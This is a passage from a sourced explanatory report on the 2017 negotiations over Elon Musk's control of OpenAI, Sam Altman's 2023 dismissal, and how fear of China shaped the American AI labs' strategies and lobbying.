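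Zilis thought Musk's co-founders would let him have nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but would not accept more control for less time. They were therefore willing to put one man in charge of a lab that they believed might build AGI, as long as an agreement guaranteed that his control would end. Sutskever had written in July that there might be a real chance of AGI in as little as four years if researchers found the right algorithm, and by that forecast Musk's control would have ended before AGI arrived.

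The founders were also bargaining over money. Brockman leaned towards dividing the shares equally, but Zilis told him she disagreed. She thought he and Sutskever would each settle for slightly more than a tenth of Musk's stake, or a little over 5.5% if Musk held 55%.

Musk answered seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

Brockman told the jury in 2026 about a 2017 meeting at which the others refused Musk absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he said, according to NDTV's *OpenAI President Claims Elon Musk Physically Threatened Him*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Co-Founder Testifies He Feared Elon Musk 'Would Attack' Him Physically* adds that Musk instead grabbed a painting and started to storm out. Brockman was a defendant, so his account calls for some caution, but Musk does not sound calm in his emails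 from those weeks either.

### Four seats out of seven

A message of 4 September describes Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60% of the equity. OpenAI (2024) attributes the message to Zilis, while the email archive attributes it to Brockman. According to CTV News, Altman later testified from memory that Musk had first suggested 90% and then come down, though never below a majority. Musk acknowledged in court that he had initially sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, according to Newsday (2026).

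Musk had set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever and Brockman on 13 September. Holders of common stock would elect three directors, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The first round of investors, mostly Musk himself, could appoint four. He didn't expect to fill those four seats immediately, but he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to about twelve as new investors and independent directors joined, or to sixteen if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

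An earlier version had given Musk three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger. The fourth seat gave him control, whereas three seats against the other founders' three would have produced ties.

| Directors on the board | Share held by Musk's four seats | Share held by the other founders' three | Votes needed to add or remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 43% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 38% | 7 |
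| 12 | 33% | 25% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 19% | 15 |

Musk was referring to the last row when he wrote that 25% was his "min comfort level". He added that if everyone else they asked to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose". Someone who planned to rule alone would be unlikely to write that, or to propose a board on which twelve others could outvote him.

But Musk could have stopped the board from growing. Under his plan, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked an eighth director, whose arrival would have ended his majority. The other founders could have used the same veto to stop him from packing the board with allies. But a stalemate would have suited him much better than them, because he would have kept 57% of the votes.

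His shares had a similar problem. In court Musk said the intention was for his majority to dilute quickly as more investors came in, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Selling new shares could have done this. If the new shares made up a fifth of the enlarged total, for example, a 55% stake would fall to 44%. But the board ordinarily decides when to sell new shares, and Musk would have controlled the board. He may well have been right about what would happen, because the company needed far more money than he wanted to provide and large investors usually ask for board seats, but nothing in his email obliged him to let it happen.

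A deadline would have solved this. If two of Musk's four seats had lapsed after three years and nobody else had joined the board, he would have had two votes out of five, or 40%, comfortably above the minimum he had named. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but was unwilling to put that in a contract (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). If Altman's account is accurate, that refusal is the best reason to think the co-founders' worry was justified.

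On 15 September, Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's wealth, registered the new company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The founders often called this a "B-corp". None of the four opposed a for-profit company as such at the time.

### The email about an "AGI dictatorship"

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. While considering their final commitment to the deal the day before, Sutskever and Brockman had realised that they had made a mistake. They had kept quiet about their concerns for fear of losing Musk or Altman as a partner. They had also avoided thinking seriously about what success would mean, because it seemed "so hubristic".

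Their argument starts from a premise that Musk already accepted. OpenAI existed to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and Musk shared their fear that Demis Hassabis could create one. Building a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he wanted would therefore defeat the purpose, and they thought another arrangement could avoid the danger. The argument doesn't depend on Musk's character. If they objected to Hassabis having that much power, liking Musk better was not a good reason to give it to him.

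Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but his co-founders wrote that he had shown them during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated being one. This is weak evidence, since plenty of founders want the title. Their conclusion that he would choose to keep control once the company made real progress towards AGI is more persuasive, because anyone who promises to give up power later has to do so when it is most valuable.

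Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they disagreed. A young lab may collapse if it loses its chief scientist, so its owner has a reason to listen to him. Once the company was on track to AGI, however, they wrote that it would be "much more important than any individual", and the owner could let him leave.

The email did not describe the better structure. Sutskever and Brockman thought the non-profit had worked because Musk and Altman were both in it and Altman acted as "a genuine counterbalance". They admitted that they had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control while Altman "stood his ground". Their existing safeguard was therefore little more than Altman's ability to restrain Musk, and they had doubts about Altman too.

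They told Altman that he had always found deep and correct answers when they were stuck. But they could not fully trust his judgement during the talks, because they did not understand his "cost function", or what he was trying to achieve. They did not see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They did not accuse him of wanting to be a dictator, and he had not asked for anything like Musk's terms.

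They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years influence their decisions. They wrote that they had not pushed harder on control because they thought their equity was good enough.

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said they could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, but he would not fund it again until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing free money for them to create a start-up. He did not respond to the argument about dictatorship. Within the hour he added that he was not telling them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Musk had already withheld funding during the negotiations, according to OpenAI, and the investor Reid Hoffman had covered the shortfall.

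Altman wrote in an email the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Courthouse News reports that he said under questioning in 2026 that he did not consider that email a formal commitment. Zilis told Musk on 22 September that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

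### Musk's explanation

Musk gave the jury a simpler reason for wanting initial control. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* quotes him as saying that if he was providing almost all the money for a for-profit company, "initial control would make sense". His claim about the money was roughly right at the time, since Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash.

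Musk also testified that the others had gone back on what they had agreed. He found this "somewhat disingenuous" and thought they wanted as many shares as possible. Their email partly supports him, since in it they admit that they changed their minds late and had thought about financial return. Altman testified that he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya" because Musk's proposed split of the equity did not reflect their work. But a wish for more shares doesn't explain their central demand of 28 August, because a guarantee about who would control AGI after two or three years would not have given any of them more shares.

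OpenAI attributes other motives to Musk. *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published by the company, says he told the founders that he needed full control because he had suffered in the past from not having it. It also says that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and that he said he needed and deserved majority equity. Neither motive requires an interest in ruling the world, but the co-founders worried about what the arrangement would permit rather than why he wanted it.

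Altman testified that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called this "particularly hair-raising". He was recalling a conversation from nearly nine years earlier, while Musk was suing to remove him from OpenAI, so the wording may not be exact. Musk may also have been thinking aloud. But shares ordinarily pass to heirs, and even a co-founder who trusted Musk completely had no reason to trust whoever inherited his control.

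### Brockman's diary

In September 2017, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Musk's lawyers later obtained the notes. Fortune (2026) calls them the most damaging evidence for Musk's claim that his co-founders had deceived him, and the judge quoted them in the January 2026 order that sent the case to trial.

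The entry shows that Brockman was thinking about his own fortune in the same month that he signed an email about preventing an AGI dictatorship. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that he values his stake at almost $30 billion. The words "our ability to choose" are about control, but they seem to refer to his and Sutskever's freedom from Musk, a much smaller concern than humanity's freedom from an AGI dictator. He could have cared about money and both kinds of freedom, but the diary makes it hard to treat the September email as a pure statement of principle.

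Brockman's notes of 6 November are mostly about how honest to be with Musk. By then Musk was trying to persuade his co-founders to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and they thought he would build a competitor there if they refused. Through Zilis, he had also asked for two more seats on the non-profit's board and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote. He thought they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", and he wrote that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

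Musk's side reads this as a confession. OpenAI published longer extracts and argues that they show people deciding not to lie, because Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms. But Fortune reports that Brockman wrote the line about a lie after a meeting where he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Brockman told the court that the notes were painful and deeply personal but that there was "nothing in there I'm ashamed of".

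The longer extracts help him somewhat. They record that Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong to push Musk out and wanted to convince him to stay. They also list the founders' options in order, starting with a B-corp that had an "appropriate control structure", so the founders were still thinking about control. But far more of the text is about fundraising and the threat of a competitor at Tesla than about a possible dictatorship.

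Musk left in February 2018. Brockman testified that Musk told the staff he would pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety, because there was no point in "the sheep" dictating safety if "the wolves" did not. The jury ruled only that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide which side had been honest in 2017.

### The same fear, turned on Altman

Altman later became chief executive, the post that he and Musk had both wanted. In 2023 he had no direct stake in OpenAI and its non-profit board could dismiss him, so he formally had far less control than Musk had asked for.

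Sutskever sat on that board. The *New Yorker* journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people for their investigation of Altman. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they quote Sutskever as saying that he did not think Altman was the person who "should have his finger on the button". Sutskever compiled secret memos about Altman's behaviour and began to rally other directors against Altman. In court he said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted.

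Farrow and Marantz traced the dismissal to an accumulation of smaller episodes rather than a single act. Sutskever and others thought these episodes showed that Altman could not be trusted with such a technology. In a trivial one, colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table-tennis player, then proving to be one of the worst in the office. Altman says the claim was probably a joke. The serious ones included allegations that he had concealed some of his financial interests and misled directors and executives about safety-testing requirements.

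Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Former directors later testified to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and "resistance to board oversight". Altman repeatedly texted to ask whether he could attend board meetings, and the directors refused, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. OpenAI also discussed a possible merger with Anthropic at that time. Most of the staff threatened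 to leave, and Sutskever publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned after five days, and new directors replaced most of those who had removed him.

Despite his regret, Sutskever had not withdrawn the accusations. In May 2026 he testified that he had gathered evidence of what he described as a pattern of deception by Altman, Quartz (2026) reports. Altman told the same court that his removal was an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had given little justification. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman first said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes. He also testified that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Fortune (2026) reports. He was less absolute with Farrow and Marantz. He acknowledged having had some problems of this kind, linked them to a wish to please people, and said he had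 changed over time.

### Control and candour

Most of the complaints about Altman, such as that he misled the board, could get the head of any company dismissed. They do not show that he wanted sole control of AGI or could have obtained it. Some of his critics told Farrow and Marantz that the problem was just dysfunctional management, which would worry even an investor who cared only about profit. In his remark about the button, Sutskever expressed a different fear, that Altman would end up making decisions that affect everyone. The board did not mention that fear in its public statement.

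An executive who isn't candid can still gain control that no contract grants him. Outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from its executives. If the chief executive misinforms them, they can still dismiss him, but they don't know when they should. Likewise, if he can get a model past a safety review by saying that the lawyers have approved it, he in practice decides whether to release it. This is the best argument for treating the memos as evidence about control of AGI, but it would be stronger if more of the reported episodes had given Altman extra power. The two most important witnesses, Sutskever and Murati, also now run their own AI companies.

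The fear of Musk was easier to check, because anyone can count the votes in his email of 13 September. His co-founders only had to decide whether the company's rules would restrain him if he changed his mind, not whether he was honest. Altman endorsed the same standard in court, saying that AGI needs "a rigorous governance structure" no matter how good the intentions of the person in charge. By that standard, Altman's own trustworthiness, which Musk's lawyers spent so much time on, should matter less than whether anyone could overrule him.

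In November 2023, OpenAI's directors tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and the staff stopped them by threatening to leave. Musk had told his co-founders in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power, and they had replied that it would not last once the company was on track to AGI. It still worked six years later, but employees used it to bring Altman back rather than to limit a chief executive's control.

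## How did fear of China and other states enter the labs' plans?

In July 2017, while OpenAI's founders were working out how to turn their non-profit into a company, Musk gave them another reason to do it. He expected the Chinese government to take whatever they built. Google had been the rival in most of their earlier emails, but over the next decade the heads of American labs talked increasingly about China, at least in public.

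Americans had worried about a foreign AI programme before. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan might dominate computing, and much of the world economy with it. The Pentagon responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over the following decade, and American companies set up a joint research consortium. The fear was about markets and military strength, and hardly at all about superintelligence. Japan's project ended in 1992 without producing the promised machines.

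### Beijing's plan and Musk's email

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The plan covered factories, health care, defence and policing, but did not announce a crash programme to build AGI.

At 3:34 the next morning Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about the plan. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied that afternoon that he agreed completely. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* give the path he proposed:

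1. A non-profit doing AI research, until the end of 2017.
2. A for-profit company doing AI research and hardware, from 2018.
3. A "government project", for which he wrote only "when: ??".

Musk answered within the minute that he had a "tentative game plan" to discuss that weekend.

As Musk's word "another" suggests, the fear of China strengthened a decision that the founders were already close to making for other reasons. On 13 July, Brockman had already reported Musk's view that a non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. On 20 July, Sutskever's regular update listed designing the for-profit structure among the lab's next tasks, along with merger talks with Cerebras, a chip start-up.

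They also don't seem to have thought of any Chinese lab as a competitor. In a letter of 12 July, Sutskever estimated how many graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, the leading labs had. He put Google Brain at about 100,000 and Facebook's lab at 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. He named no Chinese lab. Musk's email is consistent with this, since he feared that China would steal OpenAI's work, which it could do without having a leading lab of its own.

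But a company is no harder to steal from than a non-profit, so the fear of theft does little to justify Brockman's second step. It justifies the third step much better, because a government can provide security clearances, guards and counter-intelligence. A government project would also have given one state control of AGI, although the founders had set up OpenAI so that no single party would control it. Their published emails do not discuss this conflict. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, a year later than Brockman had planned, and no government project followed.

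Six weeks later, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he would not like to see anyone gain a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned, but these remarks got much less attention. Musk responded on Twitter on 4 September that he thought competition between states for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. He also thought governments would take AI from companies at gunpoint if they had to.

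Russia had no leading AI lab, so Putin's remark is better evidence of how a ruler might think about AI than of what Russia could do with it. Musk's point about governments taking AI at gunpoint applied to every government, including his own. If he was right, who owned most of OpenAI might not matter for long. Yet that same day a colleague recorded that Musk would hardly negotiate about having at least half of it.

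### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

In 2017, Altman also told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he made similar claims at several meetings. When officials asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things," and promised to supply it but never did. The officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project. One of them told the magazine that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

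On the public evidence, Altman's claim that China was already running an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project in 2017 was false, whether or not he believed it. A state project of that size should have left some trace by now, and should have produced something at least as good as the work of the Chinese labs that came close to the American frontier in 2025 and 2026. Those labs, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, are private companies that started in 2023. Intelligence agencies can miss a secret programme, so their failure to find one doesn't prove that Altman was wrong. He may have exaggerated the State Council's published plan or repeated a rumour.

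Altman had long compared AI development to the Manhattan Project, and in 2015 he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk. Marantz told WNYC Studios that China played the part of the Nazis in this analogy when the subject was national security, and Google did when it was business. Kanchwala says that Altman stressed national competition to officials, and caution and international coordination to audiences worried about safety.

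### The "countries plan"

*The New Yorker* also describes a proposal inside OpenAI to raise money from rival governments. Page Hedley, then a policy and ethics adviser at the lab, had presented ways to avoid a global arms race. Brockman reportedly suggested instead that OpenAI could play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* quotes Hedley summarizing the reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" Hedley told *The New Yorker* that the plan's supporters didn't dispute its premise, which was to consider selling Putin what might be the most destructive technology ever invented.

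Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, called the idea "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". The idea would implicitly make not paying "kind of dangerous" for a country. Suppose two hostile states can each buy access to AGI for 10. A state that has it alone gains 50 before the fee, and a state whose enemy has it alone loses 100. If both have it, neither gains an advantage.

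| | Second state pays | Second state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First state pays** | Both lose 10 | First gains 40, second loses 100 |
| **First state refuses** | First loses 100, second gains 40 | Neither gains or loses |

Each state does better by paying, whatever the other does. Both therefore pay and end up worse off than if both had refused, while the lab collects 20. The scheme works only while the two states distrust each other too much to agree to refuse, so the international cooperation that Hedley wanted would have ruined it.

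OpenAI denies this account. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, the company calls it "ridiculous" and says that people at most discussed, at a high level, frameworks that might encourage nations to cooperate. *The New Yorker*, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reports that the "countries plan" was popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. A junior researcher remembered thinking in a meeting that the plan was "completely fucking insane". Marantz said on air that one defence was that OpenAI had discussed giving the technology to these countries, not selling it.

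A version of the story had come out two years earlier, in Patel's 2024 podcast interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Aschenbrenner said several people had told him that OpenAI's leaders once laid out a plan to sell AGI through a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. He had not been there at the time or seen the memo. His sources may well have been the same people who later spoke to the magazine, so his account adds only a little evidence.

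Both sides accept that OpenAI discussed an arrangement involving several governments, but they disagree about how serious and how hostile it was. In a harmless version, all the major powers would pay for AGI and receive it together, so none of them would have a monopoly. Sutskever had proposed something like that when he said several countries should build it jointly. But in Clark's description, a country that declined to join would be in danger, which sounds much more like an auction. Clark now works at Anthropic, a competitor, and Hedley later campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, so neither is a neutral witness. The documents and the talk of resignations are better evidence. It would be surprising for staff to consider leaving over a vague idea about cooperation.

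### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He says the trouble began when he wrote a memo warning that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might steal the lab's key algorithmic secrets, and that the personnel department called the memo racist and unconstructive. Al-Sibai reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* that the stated reason for the dismissal was a leak. OpenAI disagreed with how Aschenbrenner characterised its work.

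That June he published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, applies the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to states. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks AI researchers could compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive. He warns that a dictator with such a lead could conquer other countries and then rule permanently, using robot police that never disobey.

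Aschenbrenner expected China to outbuild the United States and steal its AI secrets "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He did not claim that China was already racing to build AGI. He rated China's best language models as at most comparable to those of second-tier American labs, and said that some closely copied American open models.

The argument about building rested on chips and electricity. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, comparable to those in Nvidia's A100, though he estimated that Huawei's version was two to three times worse in performance per dollar. He admitted that nobody knew how many China could make. China had also added roughly as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total.

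Theft mattered more to Aschenbrenner. He estimated that each year's improvement in algorithms is worth roughly a threefold increase in computing power. By that estimate, a two-year lead in algorithms is worth a computing cluster 10 times as large, and a four-year lead is worth one 100 times as large. A spy who copies the algorithms removes that advantage at once, and one who copies the weights doesn't need to train a model. Aschenbrenner told Patel that DeepMind rated its own security at level zero on a scale from zero to four. He also cited the then-recent indictment of a man accused of stealing AI code by pasting it into Apple Notes and exporting it as a PDF.

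Others had the same worry. Fortune (2024) reported in March that the investor Marc Andreessen had compared the American labs to Los Alamos, which Soviet spies had penetrated. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) said that all the frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", but the published version has redactions and outsiders can't easily check the claim. The case for tighter security doesn't really depend on it, because if one man could get the code out with a notes app, a government could too.

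Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead long enough to leave time for safety work, and he did not expect a treaty to provide it. He thought nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept about 10,000 warheads, so neither could gain anything by secretly building a few more. A treaty to stop short of superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, under which the first side to cheat would win. He therefore proposed that the United States first get clearly ahead, then offer China a share of the benefits, a promise not to attack it, and an agreed ratio of computing power.

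Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest in the period before the deal. A government that believes its rival is about to gain complete dominance has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres while it still can. Aschenbrenner agreed when Patel raised this. He thought the United States might have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centres, and he called the arrangement terrible. He considered a neck-and-neck race worse, but his argument works only if China stays calm while it is losing and then trusts the United States.

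Patel also asked why anyone should beat an authoritarian system by putting the most important technology under top-down government control. Aschenbrenner replied that the private alternative meant betting on a company's chief executive as a "benevolent dictator". He said a lab with a six-month lead might have more power than any state, and he trusted courts, laws and a constitution more than a board of directors. His position matched Brockman's third step, but added a reason for preferring it to the second. The argument is persuasive only to the extent that courts could still restrain a government whose soldiers and police were machines, and Aschenbrenner himself expected a dictator to remove that protection.

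### A coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed a milder version, the "entente strategy", in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that joined. He hoped the coalition would grow until its strongest opponents were better off giving up the competition.

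Spreading control over many countries is better than having one winner, but the essay relies heavily on the members behaving well. The American government would have much more power in such a coalition than Denmark, for example, because most of the leading labs and data centres are American. By January 2026 Amodei was more worried about this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked democracies second among dangerous actors and compared them to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects.

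Within weeks, Amodei's company, Anthropic, was in a dispute of this kind. It supplied AI to the Pentagon but would not let it use the models to launch autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. In February the Trump administration barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and the Pentagon called the company a national security risk. Anthropic sued. OpenAI soon signed a contract with the Pentagon, and Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman had been negotiating for it privately while publicly supporting Anthropic's limits. A democratic government had punished a lab for refusing it two of the tools Amodei most feared an autocracy would have.

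Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, objected that the strategy is against American interests whatever one thinks of China. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the winner of the race loses control to it along with everyone else. Amodei expects the lead to provide time to solve that problem. The two disagree mostly about how much time it will take, and a coalition that had to build quickly to get its lead might have little time left to solve it.

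Another objection is that defensive preparations look aggressive to the other side. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticizes Amodei for never discussing this "security dilemma", a standard idea in international relations. China can't distinguish a coalition that wants military superiority for protection from one that wants it for conquest, so it arms itself in either case. *Against Aschenbrenner* likewise argues that *Situational Awareness* helps create the dangerous world it describes by presenting AI as a matter of national survival. Both objections are fair, but neither addresses what a democracy should do if the other side is already arming.

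### Chips and lobbying

The labs soon carried this argument from essays into their dealings with Washington. In July 2024, Altman wrote in a *Washington Post* op-ed that control of AI was the "urgent question of our time" and that the choice was between democratic and authoritarian AI, as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. An OpenAI executive drew the same contrast in Brunswick Social Value Review's *A Race for the World* (2025). He said only the United States and China could build AI at scale, and described a "zero-sum game" in which about $175 billion of infrastructure money would go either to American-backed projects or to Chinese ones.

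In this version, the prize is investment rather than a dictator's control through robot police, and an investor can fund both countries' projects. The argument also resembles one that Aschenbrenner distrusted, that the Gulf monarchs would go to China if American companies refused to build in their countries. He thought the Gulf argument sounded "eerily familiar" from what he had heard about the bidding war.

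Companies that had little to do with superintelligence also used the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day placed a full-page advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, Andreessen had called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI. The same fear could therefore support both a careful lab's request for time and an investor's demand for fewer rules.

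Anthropic has focused on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most important controllable factor that could let the CCP close the gap. He also said Anthropic was the only frontier lab to have stopped selling to companies majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions, wherever those companies operate. In a 2026 policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies already have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to stop giving it away.

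The paper relies on an estimate that Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Nvidia's capacity would go from 25 times Huawei's to 50 times in a year. Yet Chinese models were close behind American ones. Anthropic says this is because Chinese labs smuggle chips, rent American chips in foreign data centres, and use distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). In July 2026, Amodei asked for tighter controls on both chips and distillation, Axios reported.

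If Anthropic is right, stricter enforcement should widen the gap. But Chinese researchers may also have learned to do more with fewer chips, in which case the controls will delay China less than the hardware figures suggest. Huawei is not China's only source of chips, and Nvidia sells to the whole world, so the 4% figure does not directly compare the two countries. On Aschenbrenner's estimate of algorithmic progress, the four-month gap that some observers gave for open models in 2026 amounts to a factor of only about 1.5. He had expected Western labs to be well ahead by default, but he had also warned that they would throw their lead away, so his forecast was arguably half right.

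By June 2026 Amodei was calling for an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to separate itself from autocracies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he still treated the state as both a protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thought it might work against biological weapons because dictators don't want bioterrorism either.

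### What Chinese officials and founders wanted

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the story of an escalating race powerful but misleading, since China's strategy favoured long-term development. That year's policies mostly support this. In August 2025 China's State Council set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including 90% adoption of intelligent devices and agents by 2030, but it set no date for AGI. The only publicly known proposal by an official body for the kind of project that Altman had attributed to China came from an American congressional commission, which recommended in late 2024 that the United States start a "Manhattan Project" to acquire AGI.

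But China's leaders showed some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's central leadership, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence" and to preventing its risks. The Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, so it is unclear how ambitious the statement was. Anthropic looks more at capability than at declared aims, because a country that trains nearly the best models for commercial reasons can change its purpose faster than its rivals can respond.

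Some Chinese scientists did ask for a national effort. Zhu Songchun left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023, as a member of China's national political advisory body, he urged the government to give AGI the importance it once gave "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and first satellite. China started that programme to avoid facing nuclear-armed rivals without nuclear weapons of its own, so Zhu's comparison is close to a Chinese version of the Manhattan Project analogy.

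Zhu is an awkward example for anyone who fears a Chinese lead, because he doubts that large language models will produce general intelligence and has worked on systems that learn from little data. He has also said that he returned to China largely because of the resources it offered him. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and says it aims at AGI, has complained more about American restrictions on chips than about American power in general. In 2024 he argued that China could not remain a follower forever.

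The closest Chinese counterpart to the American fear came from the government. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned at a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed an international organisation for cooperation. Like Zhu and Liang, he expressed a fear that others would shut China out, and did not mention an American AGI dictatorship. Chinese founders have good reasons to present their work as a service to the nation and to avoid the subject of dictatorship, so their public statements may not reliably show what they fear.

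### From victory to negotiation

A few weeks after his advertisement about winning the AI war, Wang published a different argument with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, and Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. They thought that any state would sabotage a rival's project as it approached superintelligence, by hacking it or if necessary by attacking the data centres, so a country that raced alone would invite an attack and gain nothing. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* summarises their alternative as a detente, in which nations develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and negotiate how to share the benefits. Aschenbrenner had conceded the danger of such attacks to Patel, but Wang, Schmidt and Hendrycks treated it as a reason not to start the race. Their argument assumes that each side can see the other's progress, which is easier when that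 progress comes from a giant data centre than from a new algorithm.

By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to escape human control, though such tools would be of little use without China's participation.

The two governments took a first step that September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called an AI dialogue in its statement. The next exchange is due by November. The incident channel helps with both governments' fear of an accident or a machine that nobody controls. But it doesn't limit what either country may build, and the American chip controls, which are meant to keep China behind, are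 still in force.

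## What safeguards did the labs build against control by one party, and did they hold?

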